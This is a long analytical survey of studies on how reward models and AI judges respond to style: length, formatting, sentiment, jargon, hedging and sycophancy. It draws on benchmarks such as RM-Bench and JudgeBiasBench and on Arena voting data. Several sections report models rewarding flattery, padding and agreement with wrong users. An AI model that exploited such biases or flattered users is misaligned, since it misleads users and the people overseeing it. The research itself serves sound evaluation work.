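Scoring one-word answers avoids the need for rewrites. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 of them, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. The researchers tested ten open reward models, including ArmoRM, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

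To measure sentiment, the researchers used two word lists from psychology, one of which rates words from −5 to 5. Rewards rose with sentiment, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. The same was true of nine models with a prompt about the "best" thing ever.

A reward model that rewarded only right answers would show much the same slope, so the slope doesn't establish that reward models favour cheerful language. The prompt asks for something great, which makes "love" a reasonable answer and "massacres" an unreasonable one. With one-word answers, style can't be varied separately from content, because changing the sentiment changes the answer.

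When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing ever, negative words got higher rewards, so the models do not simply reward positive words more whatever the question. However, rewards changed more steeply with sentiment among negative words than among positive ones in only five of the ten models. With the positive prompt, rewards had changed more steeply among positive words in eight or nine. This difference could reflect a remaining preference for positivity, but it is weak evidence for one, since people may also agree less about degrees of badness.

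Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find longer answers that one small reward model scored highly. Answers stressing that the question is subjective did especially well when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which they suggest may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment. The best three-token answer to "worst" scored 4.6, compared with 9.4 for "greatest", but this gap is weak evidence of such avoidance because a reward model's zero point can shift between prompts.

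Word frequency is more likely to be a spurious attribute. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, more common words earned significantly higher rewards in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency in English has little to do with whether it names the worst thing ever, though very rare words may also be more obscure answers. If anything, this is a preference for simpler vocabulary, so reward models do not seem to favour complexity in every form.

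### A regression on human preference data

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for the drivers of reward in full-length responses. They used the 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as having or lacking 19 features. Two were the intended goals of training, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the researchers call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression:

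reward = constant for the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 or 0, so its coefficient β estimates how much higher the reward is for responses that have it, with the other listed features held equal. The reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, gave scores between −8.5 and 6.2. Harmlessness (β = 2.09), protecting privacy, helpfulness, eloquence (β = 0.81) and positive sentiment raised the reward most.

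Revel and colleagues ran the same regression on an earlier version of the model that had not yet trained on HH-RLHF. Its coefficient was −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. After training on these human choices, the model rewarded harmlessness and gave less weight to eloquence. Both versions' scores span about 14 or 15 points, so a change of scale doesn't explain the drop in the eloquence coefficient.

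The regression is better than the naive comparison because the constant for each prompt removes differences between prompts, and the other features account for some of what eloquent responses have in common. But it can't establish causation, since it controls only for the features it includes. If eloquent answers also tend to be more accurate, and accuracy isn't one of those features, the coefficient for eloquence will include part of the reward for accuracy.

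The labels are another weak point, because GPT-4 Turbo judged which answers were eloquent and may have been more likely to call an answer eloquent if it was good in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that some labels change when a different language model does the labelling.

Heavily overlapping features can also make the regression's estimates unstable, so the researchers dropped any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5. This factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict, so a factor above 5 means an R² above 0.8. A dropped feature may still affect the reward, and the estimates for the remaining features then include its effect.

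*SEAL* also includes a small rewriting test, which is closer to an experiment. The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open language model, to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. They kept only the pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model matched human choices on 74% of pairs in the full dataset and 71% of the rewritten pairs.

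Of the features tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model would newly disagree with people rose by a factor of 1.13 when the response they had preferred became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the response they had rejected became more positive. These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% chance to about 11%. The test also used only one rewrite, so it can't separate the effect of tone from that of Mistral's other edits, which RATE is meant to do.

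### Attributes that rise together

ArmoRM's own scores suggest how hard it is to separate these attributes in ordinary data. The model scores a response on 19 named qualities, including helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity, then combines the scores into a single reward using weights that depend on the prompt. Across 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, the rank correlation was 0.77 between complexity and verbosity and 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, where 1 would mean that the two scores put every response in the same order.

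ArmoRM's ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so it rates very few responses as helpful but incorrect, or correct but unhelpful. Any method that uses existing responses has to estimate the separate effects of the two qualities from those few cases. Complexity and verbosity present the same problem, though less severely.

ArmoRM can tell the qualities apart to some extent, despite the correlations. The human ratings in HelpSteer2, a later version of HelpSteer, can be used to pick pairs of responses that differ clearly in one quality and only slightly in the others. On pairs that differed in verbosity, ArmoRM's verbosity score matched the human ratings 95% of the time. Its complexity score matched them on 86% of the pairs that differed in complexity, although there were only 35 such pairs. On pairs that differed in helpfulness, its helpfulness score picked the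 more helpful response 67% of the time, less often than its safety score (71%) or engagement score (72%) did.

### Why a bigger effect does not mean a higher priority

In the table of ArmoRM's scores, the double-rewrite effect of sentiment in HH-RLHF is five times that of helpfulness. Even if larger samples confirmed those figures, they would not show that ArmoRM puts sentiment above helpfulness. The measured effect of an attribute depends on how far the rewrite moves it as well as on how much the reward model cares about it. If the relationship is roughly linear, then

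measured effect = reward per unit of the attribute × number of units moved

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the reward for each point of helpfulness on some rating scale and 0.1 for each point of positive sentiment. If the sentiment rewrites raise sentiment by four points and the helpfulness rewrites raise helpfulness by half a point, the measured effects are 0.4 for sentiment and 0.25 for helpfulness. Sentiment looks more important, although each point of helpfulness adds five times as much reward.

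GPT-4o's rewrites change some attributes much more than others. It can reverse the sentiment of a film review by changing adjectives. One review called a film "well crafted" but complained about its jumble of subplots. After two rewrites, the review was far more positive, calling the film "beautifully crafted" and its story "a rich tapestry". Making an answer more helpful takes knowledge, and GPT-4o could not see the question. In one of the eight helpfulness examples it seems to have changed nothing, since all three versions scored exactly 0.15391.

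Two more of the randomly chosen examples illustrate this. One user asked whether a passage about separation anxiety was biased. The more complex answer called the passage "devoid of personal opinions", the simpler one called it "free of personal opinions", and the more complex one scored 0.009 higher. Another user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s. The original answer listed five, and the unhelpful version listed none. GPT-4o then tried to make the unhelpful version helpful again. The result was friendlier but still listed no songs, and it scored 0.009 higher than the unhelpful version. By RATE's measure, complexity and helpfulness therefore had equal effects in these two cases, even though deleting the songs had lowered the reward by 0.043.

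Cohen's d puts reward models on a common scale but not attributes, so it doesn't solve this. Researchers could have people rate every version for sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, then divide each change in reward by the change in rating. That would at least show which rewrites didn't change the ratings. But we have no reason to think one point of complexity is equivalent to one point of helpfulness, so the comparison also needs some measure of how much each change is worth to the person who asked.

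## Do reward models like these attributes more than people do?

The simplest way to find out how much the person who asked would value a change is to see whether people choose the changed version. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's choices with those of reward models on pairs of rewritten responses. Websites that rank chatbots by public vote have also tried to estimate how much style affects the votes.

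### When is a preference for style a mistake?

Style can be part of helpfulness, as in the warm reply to the user panicking about a presentation. Numbered steps make it easier for someone resetting a router to find their place in the instructions on their phone after looking away to do each step. Detail is arguably part of a reply's substance. A reward model that gave no credit for warmth, layout or detail would be wrong.

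But this justifies rewarding style only as far as users want it, or would want it on reflection. These can differ, as when someone chooses a reply that calls their business plan brilliant, loses their savings, and wishes they had chosen the other reply.

Choices are much easier to record than reflection, so most of the evidence concerns choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared people's choices with what they say they want. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people described their priorities for AI models and then rated 29,347 responses on a scale of 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, ratings were 5.6 points higher for each extra standard deviation of length, 3.7 points higher for similarity in meaning to the prompt (a rough measure of relevance), and 1.9 points higher for lists and headings.

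People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. So for length, at least, what people ask for seems consistent with what they reward. Using keyword rules, the researchers also found that 24% of participants had asked for more length or detail and 7% for brevity, though the rules missed most requests of both kinds.

That is a weaker defence of rewarding length than it looks, because the median response in PRISM had only 57 words, and when answers are that short, a longer one probably says more. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but we can't tell from their ratings whether they were right.

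### The same pairs, judged by people and by models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite on answers by GPT-4o to vary one attribute at a time. They tested five attributes:

- length
- structure, mainly list formatting
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user and validation of their views
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

Each attribute had 100 queries. For length, structure and jargon, these were one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous language models. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness queries were research questions about language technology.

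Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the responses in each pair. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two responses directly. Three people also judged each pair, with the option of calling a tie, and the majority set the human label. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain labelled the pairs for four of the attributes. Three of the researchers labelled the vagueness pairs because those questions needed expertise.

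For pair i, let Δᵢ be the reward for the version with more of the attribute minus the reward for the version with less. Let Hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the version with more of it, and 0 otherwise. Writing 1[Δᵢ > 0] for a quantity that is 1 when Δᵢ is positive and 0 when it isn't, the two measures over N pairs are:

skew rate = (1/N) Σ 1[Δᵢ > 0]

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |1[Δᵢ > 0] − Hᵢ|

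The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the reply with more of the attribute. The human skew rate is the average of Hᵢ, and a good reward model's rate should be close to it. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. Equal skew rates don't guarantee a low miscalibration rate. If a model picks the flattering reply in half the pairs and people pick it in the other half, both have a skew rate of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

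| Attribute | Reward models' skew rate | People's skew rate | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below people's | about 50% | about 41% |

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. (The ceiling for length in the table follows from that average and the other four figures.)

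Lists had by far the highest skew rate, but they are also where the reward models did best when compared with people. People chose the structured version about as often as the models did, so by this standard the models' preference for lists is mostly not an error. A high skew rate alone is therefore poor evidence of bias.

Jargon shows the reverse. The reward models picked the technical version slightly less than half the time, but people picked it in only about a fifth of pairs. The reward models also failed to identify which technical answers people would prefer. Given the two skew rates, if the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49% of pairs. The actual rate was above 50%.

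The judges differed from the reward models most clearly on sycophancy. They chose the more agreeable reply in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50% and the reward models slightly less often than people. Both kinds of model chose longer and vaguer replies more often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference in an attribute between two responses correlated with which response won. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The researchers describe the attributes as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, which is fair as a comparison of sizes. The opposite signs seem more important, because they mean that the model tended to favour these attributes while people, if anything, leaned slightly against them.

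### How far to trust the gaps

The human figures are consistent with 30 out of 89 pairs for length and 19 out of 91 for jargon, after dropping pairs without a clear winner. The sampling error for length is about ten percentage points either way, so people's true skew rate could plausibly be from 24% to 44%. Even 44% is well below the reward models' 60.1%.

Disagreement among the raters is a bigger difficulty. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or 71% if they also called a tie a third of the time. The actual raters averaged 71.9% for length. As a group they clearly leaned towards shorter answers, but they hardly agreed on which pairs had a better longer answer.

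Suppose a second panel favoured longer responses at the same rate as the first, but its choices on individual pairs were otherwise unrelated. The two panels would disagree on 2 × 0.337 × 0.663 ≈ 45% of the length pairs, which is at least as often as the reward models disagreed with the first panel (the miscalibration rate). So the gap in skew rates is better evidence than the miscalibration rate that these models overvalue length.

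Neither measure uses the size of the reward. A model that added 0.01 for every list could have a skew rate of 100%, even though the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a labeller would choose the list only 50.25% of the time. The reward models and people agree on which version of a structured pair is better, but the models could still reward structure too much.

The rewriting instructions also raise some doubts. GPT-4o had to write the jargon version for "a technically proficient audience" and the plain version for non-experts, but crowdworkers chose between them, and engineers might have chosen differently. The instruction for vagueness asked for an overview without enough detail, which makes the vague answer worse almost by definition. The reward models' 61% therefore looks bad, but it is hardly a test of style. In the appendix, the instruction for removing sycophancy appears where the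 one for removing structure should be. This is presumably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure result would need another explanation.

### Style in the votes of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on questions they wrote themselves, and in far larger numbers. The site ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with a strength β for each language model. In 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running it, added style to the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, known as style control:

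P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · Δ_f)

Here Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a style feature f, and γ_f is the weight that best fits the votes. LMSYS used length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages as features. It divided each difference by the two answers' total for that feature, so a 20-token difference counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then put the features on a common scale.

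Length had a weight of 0.249, and lists, headers and bold had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. The length weight means that, between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers containing them.

Under style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The Llama 4 launch in 2025 made the adjustment better known. Meta had entered an experimental chat version of its Maverick model, and The Decoder reported that this version dropped from second place to fifth under style control.

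In April 2025 LMArena, the company that grew out of the project and is now called Arena, added controls for emoji and tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each conversation's replies on a five-step scale. The weights were −0.043 for negative, −0.026 for neutral, 0.015 for positive and 0.029 for very positive. Emoji had almost no weight (−0.004), and length still had by far the largest, at 0.238. With these controls, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell again, and Claude 3.7 rose.

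The raw win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But those rates also reflect other ways in which cheerful and dismissive replies tend to differ. In LMArena's example of a negative reply, the chatbot scolds the user for a redundant detail in a riddle about Sally's sisters and also answers the riddle incorrectly. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

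Arena still publishes style-controlled rankings, but not for everything. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it returned the web search ranking to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

### A newer analysis of French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the same approach to Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. Its main analysis of formatting used 137,113 votes on 116 language models, and the analysis that added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure used about 127,000 votes.

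When the formula included only formatting, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. When it included everything, the increase was 17% for variety of vocabulary within each stretch of 50 words, 11% for bold, 8% for length and under 2% for lists. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose by 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

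Length had the largest weight in Chatbot Arena, but bold text outweighs length in the French votes. *RSI Arena* (2026), with far fewer votes, also gives lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) larger weights than length (0.17), even though the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in models or users. But the features overlap so heavily that their weights depend on what else is in the formula, and the analyses don't all measure differences the same way. It would be a mistake to treat any one of these weights as the correct reward for bold text.

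I think these votes are compatible with the crowdworkers' usual preference for the shorter answer, because the answers differed in length for different reasons. When one chatbot naturally writes more than another, the extra text often contains an extra reason or example, whereas much of the text GPT-4o adds is padding because it has to lengthen a finished answer without changing anything else. People could easily like the extra reasons and examples but dislike the padding.

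The French data fit this explanation. Among answers of below-average length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning. Among longer answers, the increase was 6%.

### What style control takes away

LMSYS presented style control as a first step towards separating style from substance. Whether it separates them depends on why people prefer the styled answers. Suppose two chatbots are equally accurate, but one also explains its reasoning, which makes its answers one standard deviation longer. Users like the explanations, which raises that chatbot's Bradley–Terry score by 0.25. If longer answers generally win for the same reason, style control gives length a weight of 0.25 and the two chatbots get equal scores, which removes a real advantage.

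Now suppose the extra text is padding that impresses people who skim. The votes, weights and adjusted ranking could all be the same, but this time the correction would be right. More votes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

If formatting merely misled voters, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that involve no voting. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by comparing the ranking of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, though none of the differences was statistically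 clear.

This is only weak evidence against treating style control as a pure correction, because the benchmarks include science questions, mathematics and programming. A ranking could get worse at predicting mathematics scores while getting better at reflecting the quality of advice. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right. The adjusted ranking estimates which chatbot would win if both wrote in the same style, and the raw ranking shows which wins as they are.

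The same caution applies to a reward model, because subtracting everything that correlates with length from its scores would remove the reward for explanations people want as well as for padding they dislike.

### How good a standard are human choices?

The rewritten pairs come closer to isolating style than the votes do, but they cover about 100 short English questions per attribute. The four reward models also all learned from the same collection of preference data, and a different collection might have produced different preferences.

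Every pair was also a single exchange, and people may care less about formatting as a conversation goes on. In the French votes, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning after one question and 3% after several. The figures for varied vocabulary were 16% and 14%. Users decide whether to continue, so the drop for bold text may reflect who continues and why. It could also mean that results from single exchanges overstate how much people value bold text in ordinary use.

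The appeal of formatting also depends on the task. In the French data, bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of being preferred when users wanted advice and 35% higher odds when they wanted a summary, but it had no clear benefit in translations. A reward model could match the average human preference for bold text and still misjudge how much people like it in both advice and translations.

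The crowdworkers' task was supposed to take three or four minutes, and they had to justify their choices, which probably made them read more carefully than a casual voter would. But they were judging answers to someone else's question and never had to act on the advice. Raters can also mistake assertive or complicated writing for accuracy.

If quick judgements make people overvalue style, then agreement with people is too lenient a test of reward models. This would hardly make the models look better on length and jargon, where people already chose the plainer version more often. It matters more for lists, where people and reward models both chose the structured answer nearly every time. Nobody checked whether those people would have understood or remembered more of the structured answer than of the prose.

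## Does the better-styled answer win when it is the wrong one?

Even if people are right to like lists, a reward model can still score a neatly formatted mistake above a plain correct answer, as in the February 1900 example. Pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style test for this directly, without requiring anyone to decide how much bullet points improve an answer. However, the test can miss cases where a model overvalues style. A model that adds 2 points for being correct and 1 for a richer style always passes, even if users would hardly notice the style that earns the extra point.

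### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong.

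For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong solution, comparing answers with known ones or running the code to check. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked both versions. For safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

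Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. Comparing three right versions with three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the same style in the Normal ones and the plainer style in the Hard ones.

A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three. One that responded only to style would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. These were some of the results in 2024:

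| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but its accuracy fell by 28 points when the wrong answer had the richer style (Hard). Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on Hard, and all but SOLAR did worse on Hard than on Easy. OffsetBias did better than FsfairX on Hard, but it still lost 22 points between Normal and Hard despite its corrections.

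Liu, Yao and colleagues note that 46.6% is worse than guessing, but they overstate the effect of style when they liken many reward models to "style preference models". A model that responded only to style would score 0% on Hard, so content must considerably affect the Skywork model's scores.

Some Hard comparisons also involve more than style. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, and in chat the concise right answers average 40 tokens while the detailed wrong ones average 406. The longer answer may contain much true and relevant information alongside its error, which could reasonably raise its score. The comparison between plain and Markdown versions of detailed answers isolates style better, because GPT-4o was instructed to remove the formatting without changing the content.

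Formatting causes some of the failures. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppressed the internal features that responded to Markdown in six reward models, and the models' Hard scores rose by an average of 7.3 points.

### Newer scores, and a trap in comparing them

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the Hard comparisons. Their average score was 52.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B scored highest, at 60.0%, and editing its final layer raised its score to 66.9%.

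The apparent progress is hard to measure because the two sets of results use different averages. The 2024 scores weight the four subject areas equally, whereas the 2026 scores weight every prompt equally, so the large safety section counts for more. RM-Mistral-7B scored 34.9% in 2024 and 44.6% in 2026, but weighting the areas equally would lower its newer score to about 38%.

On the same basis, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model would score about 55%, which still nearly matches the 2024 score of Nemotron, a model 200 times its size.

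Scores also varied widely by subject. The five models' mean Hard score was 84.7% for safety, 40.9% for mathematics, 32.4% for code and 26.1% for chat. Formatting rarely decides between a refusal and harmful instructions because their content differs so much, but it can have more influence when comparing a correct program with a buggy one, since the two may differ by a single character.

### Missing the mistake

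In one RM-Bench example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. When the wrong answer also ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66, above the correct answer's score.

The extra phrase raised the score by a modest 0.19 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to labellers choosing the longer version about 55% of the time. The error lowered the score by only 0.01 points, so even a slight preference for longer answers was enough to make the wrong answer win.

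The same thing probably explains many of the failures in mathematics and code. Nemotron scores correctness separately from verbosity, but Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Removing such a model's bias towards Markdown would stop it from systematically favouring wrong answers that are formatted, but its choices in these subjects would then be close to random.

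*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgement errors from judgement biases. A judgement error occurs when a model misjudges quality because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, as when it accepts 7 as the square root of 36. A judgement bias occurs when changing something irrelevant to the task changes the model's verdict, even though quality stays the same.

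JudgeBiasBench is designed to measure only bias. It starts from pairs of responses with human preference labels and samples 500 pairs for each of 12 types of bias. A controlled rewriting step adds an irrelevant attribute, and a strong language model then filters out pairs in which the rewrite changed which response is better. The bias measure counts only pairs that the model being tested judged correctly before the rewrite, so mistakes it would have made anyway don't count as bias.

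Seven of the 12 types concern the surface of the response: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. The paper illustrates sentiment with a gloomy right answer, "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11", and a cheerful wrong one, in which it is "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. RATE can't test whether a reward model favours the second answer because it is cheerful, since it doesn't set sentiment against correctness.

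Zhou and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models and 11 language-model judges. They found substantial biases in both groups, though the patterns varied by model. A judge that can write out its reasoning can therefore still be swayed by surface features.

On the seven surface types, Liu, Miao and colleagues found that their five reward models picked the better response 67.0% of the time on average. This figure covers all pairs, not only those the models had originally judged correctly, so some of the remaining 33% must be ordinary errors, and we can't tell from it how many verdicts the added attributes changed.

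### Padding, hedging and agreeing with the user

RM-Bench varies length and formatting together. *One Bias After Another* isolates length and two other attributes. It tests four reward models that were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and an older one, from 2023, based on the language model DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong solution to each. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then padded the right solutions to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

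The hedging test compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. In the agreement test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Right solution wins, unpadded | Right solution wins, padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Agrees with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
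| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% with padding, but only because the researchers padded the right solutions. If they had padded the wrong ones instead, its accuracy would presumably have been very low.

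The four newer models, by contrast, chose the wrong solution more often when the right one was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so in 44% of cases, compared with 19% before padding. Its developers and Skywork's had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* suggests that they overcorrected. A correct 477-word solution to a school arithmetic problem is longer than necessary, but still more useful than a short wrong one. The drop may be partly justified, though, because a small language model wrote the padding and could have introduced mistakes or confusion.

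AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards rose with length on the varied responses in RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.37. That correlation alone would have given the opposite impression of the model, but the longer responses there may be better or answer different kinds of prompts, as in the data behind the misleading naive estimates of length bias.

Hedging lowered every model's accuracy, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems, Skywork-Llama-8B chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one 73.5% of the time. A direct right answer is better than a hedged one, so some penalty is reasonable, but it shouldn't be large enough for a wrong answer to win. DeBERTa was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss isn't a sign of better judgement.

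The penalty also applied to wrong answers, where hedging would have been appropriate. When both versions were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the confident one on 99.3% of the mathematics questions. Training a policy on those rewards would not teach it to sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. However, these results come from one stock phrase, and a response that explained what was uncertain and why might score higher.

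Agreement with the user is a borderline case of style, because agreeing here means giving a different answer, not wording the same answer differently. The test keeps the candidate answers the same and changes only the user's message, by adding a line such as "I think the answer is 12". It therefore measures how much the user's opinion affects the reward for an answer's content.

The researchers kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the right answer first when the user suggested no answer. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models ranked it above the right one in 24% to 63% of cases. It would be reasonable for a reward model to give the user's opinion some weight if it were unsure, and it may have ranked the right answer first by only a small margin.

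DeBERTa's 63% probably reflects instability as well as deference. When the user suggested the right answer, DeBERTa ranked that answer first only 60% of the time, even though it had previously done so on all of these questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the suggested answer first 99.6% of the time when it was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong, which looks much more like deference.

### Checking an answer against its question

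The user's message can also have too little influence on a reward model's score. A response is only correct as an answer to a particular question, so removing the question should make it much harder for a reward model to score responses correctly. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reward models for mathematical reasoning, which learn from solutions labelled right or wrong rather than from people's preferences between two responses.

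The researchers used a reward model to choose the best of n solutions to each problem (best-of-n) and measured how often the chosen solution was right, averaged over four problem sets. They then repeated the selection after changing the reward model's input.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama 8B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
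| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Question without the second half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |

Removing the question lowered the Skywork model's score by only 0.4 points, but choosing the best of 16 answers had raised it by only 2.1, so there was little to lose. The Llama model is more informative because it gained 10.4 points with the question and still gained 7.4 without it.

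Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the problem. Their other results make this less certain, because the models evidently compare the solution with the question when there is one. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions eliminated the Llama model's entire gain, and changing the numbers in a question altered the Skywork model's rewards more than deleting the question did.

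Reward models can do without the problem, probably because a worked solution usually repeats the important parts. If a solution begins "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5", a reward model can check the subtraction without seeing the problem. But it can't tell whether Anna gave away 5 apples or 5 bags of apples in the original problem, so a solution based on a misreading would look correct if the rest of the reasoning was sound.

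The small loss from removing the question means either that such misreadings were rare among these solutions or that the reward models often missed them even when given the question. The second would be worrying for advice and explanation, where a fluent, well-organised response to a slightly different question can easily pass for a good one. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, and it covered only mathematics.

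### The favoured style varies between models

Liu, Miao and colleagues built the Arena-StyleConflict test set from real votes instead of rewritten answers. They started with a public set of about 140,000 human preferences collected by Arena and kept single exchanges in English, without code, in which the vote had a clear winner. From these they selected pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but the voter chose the shorter one. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

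| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | JudgeBiasBench, surface types | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
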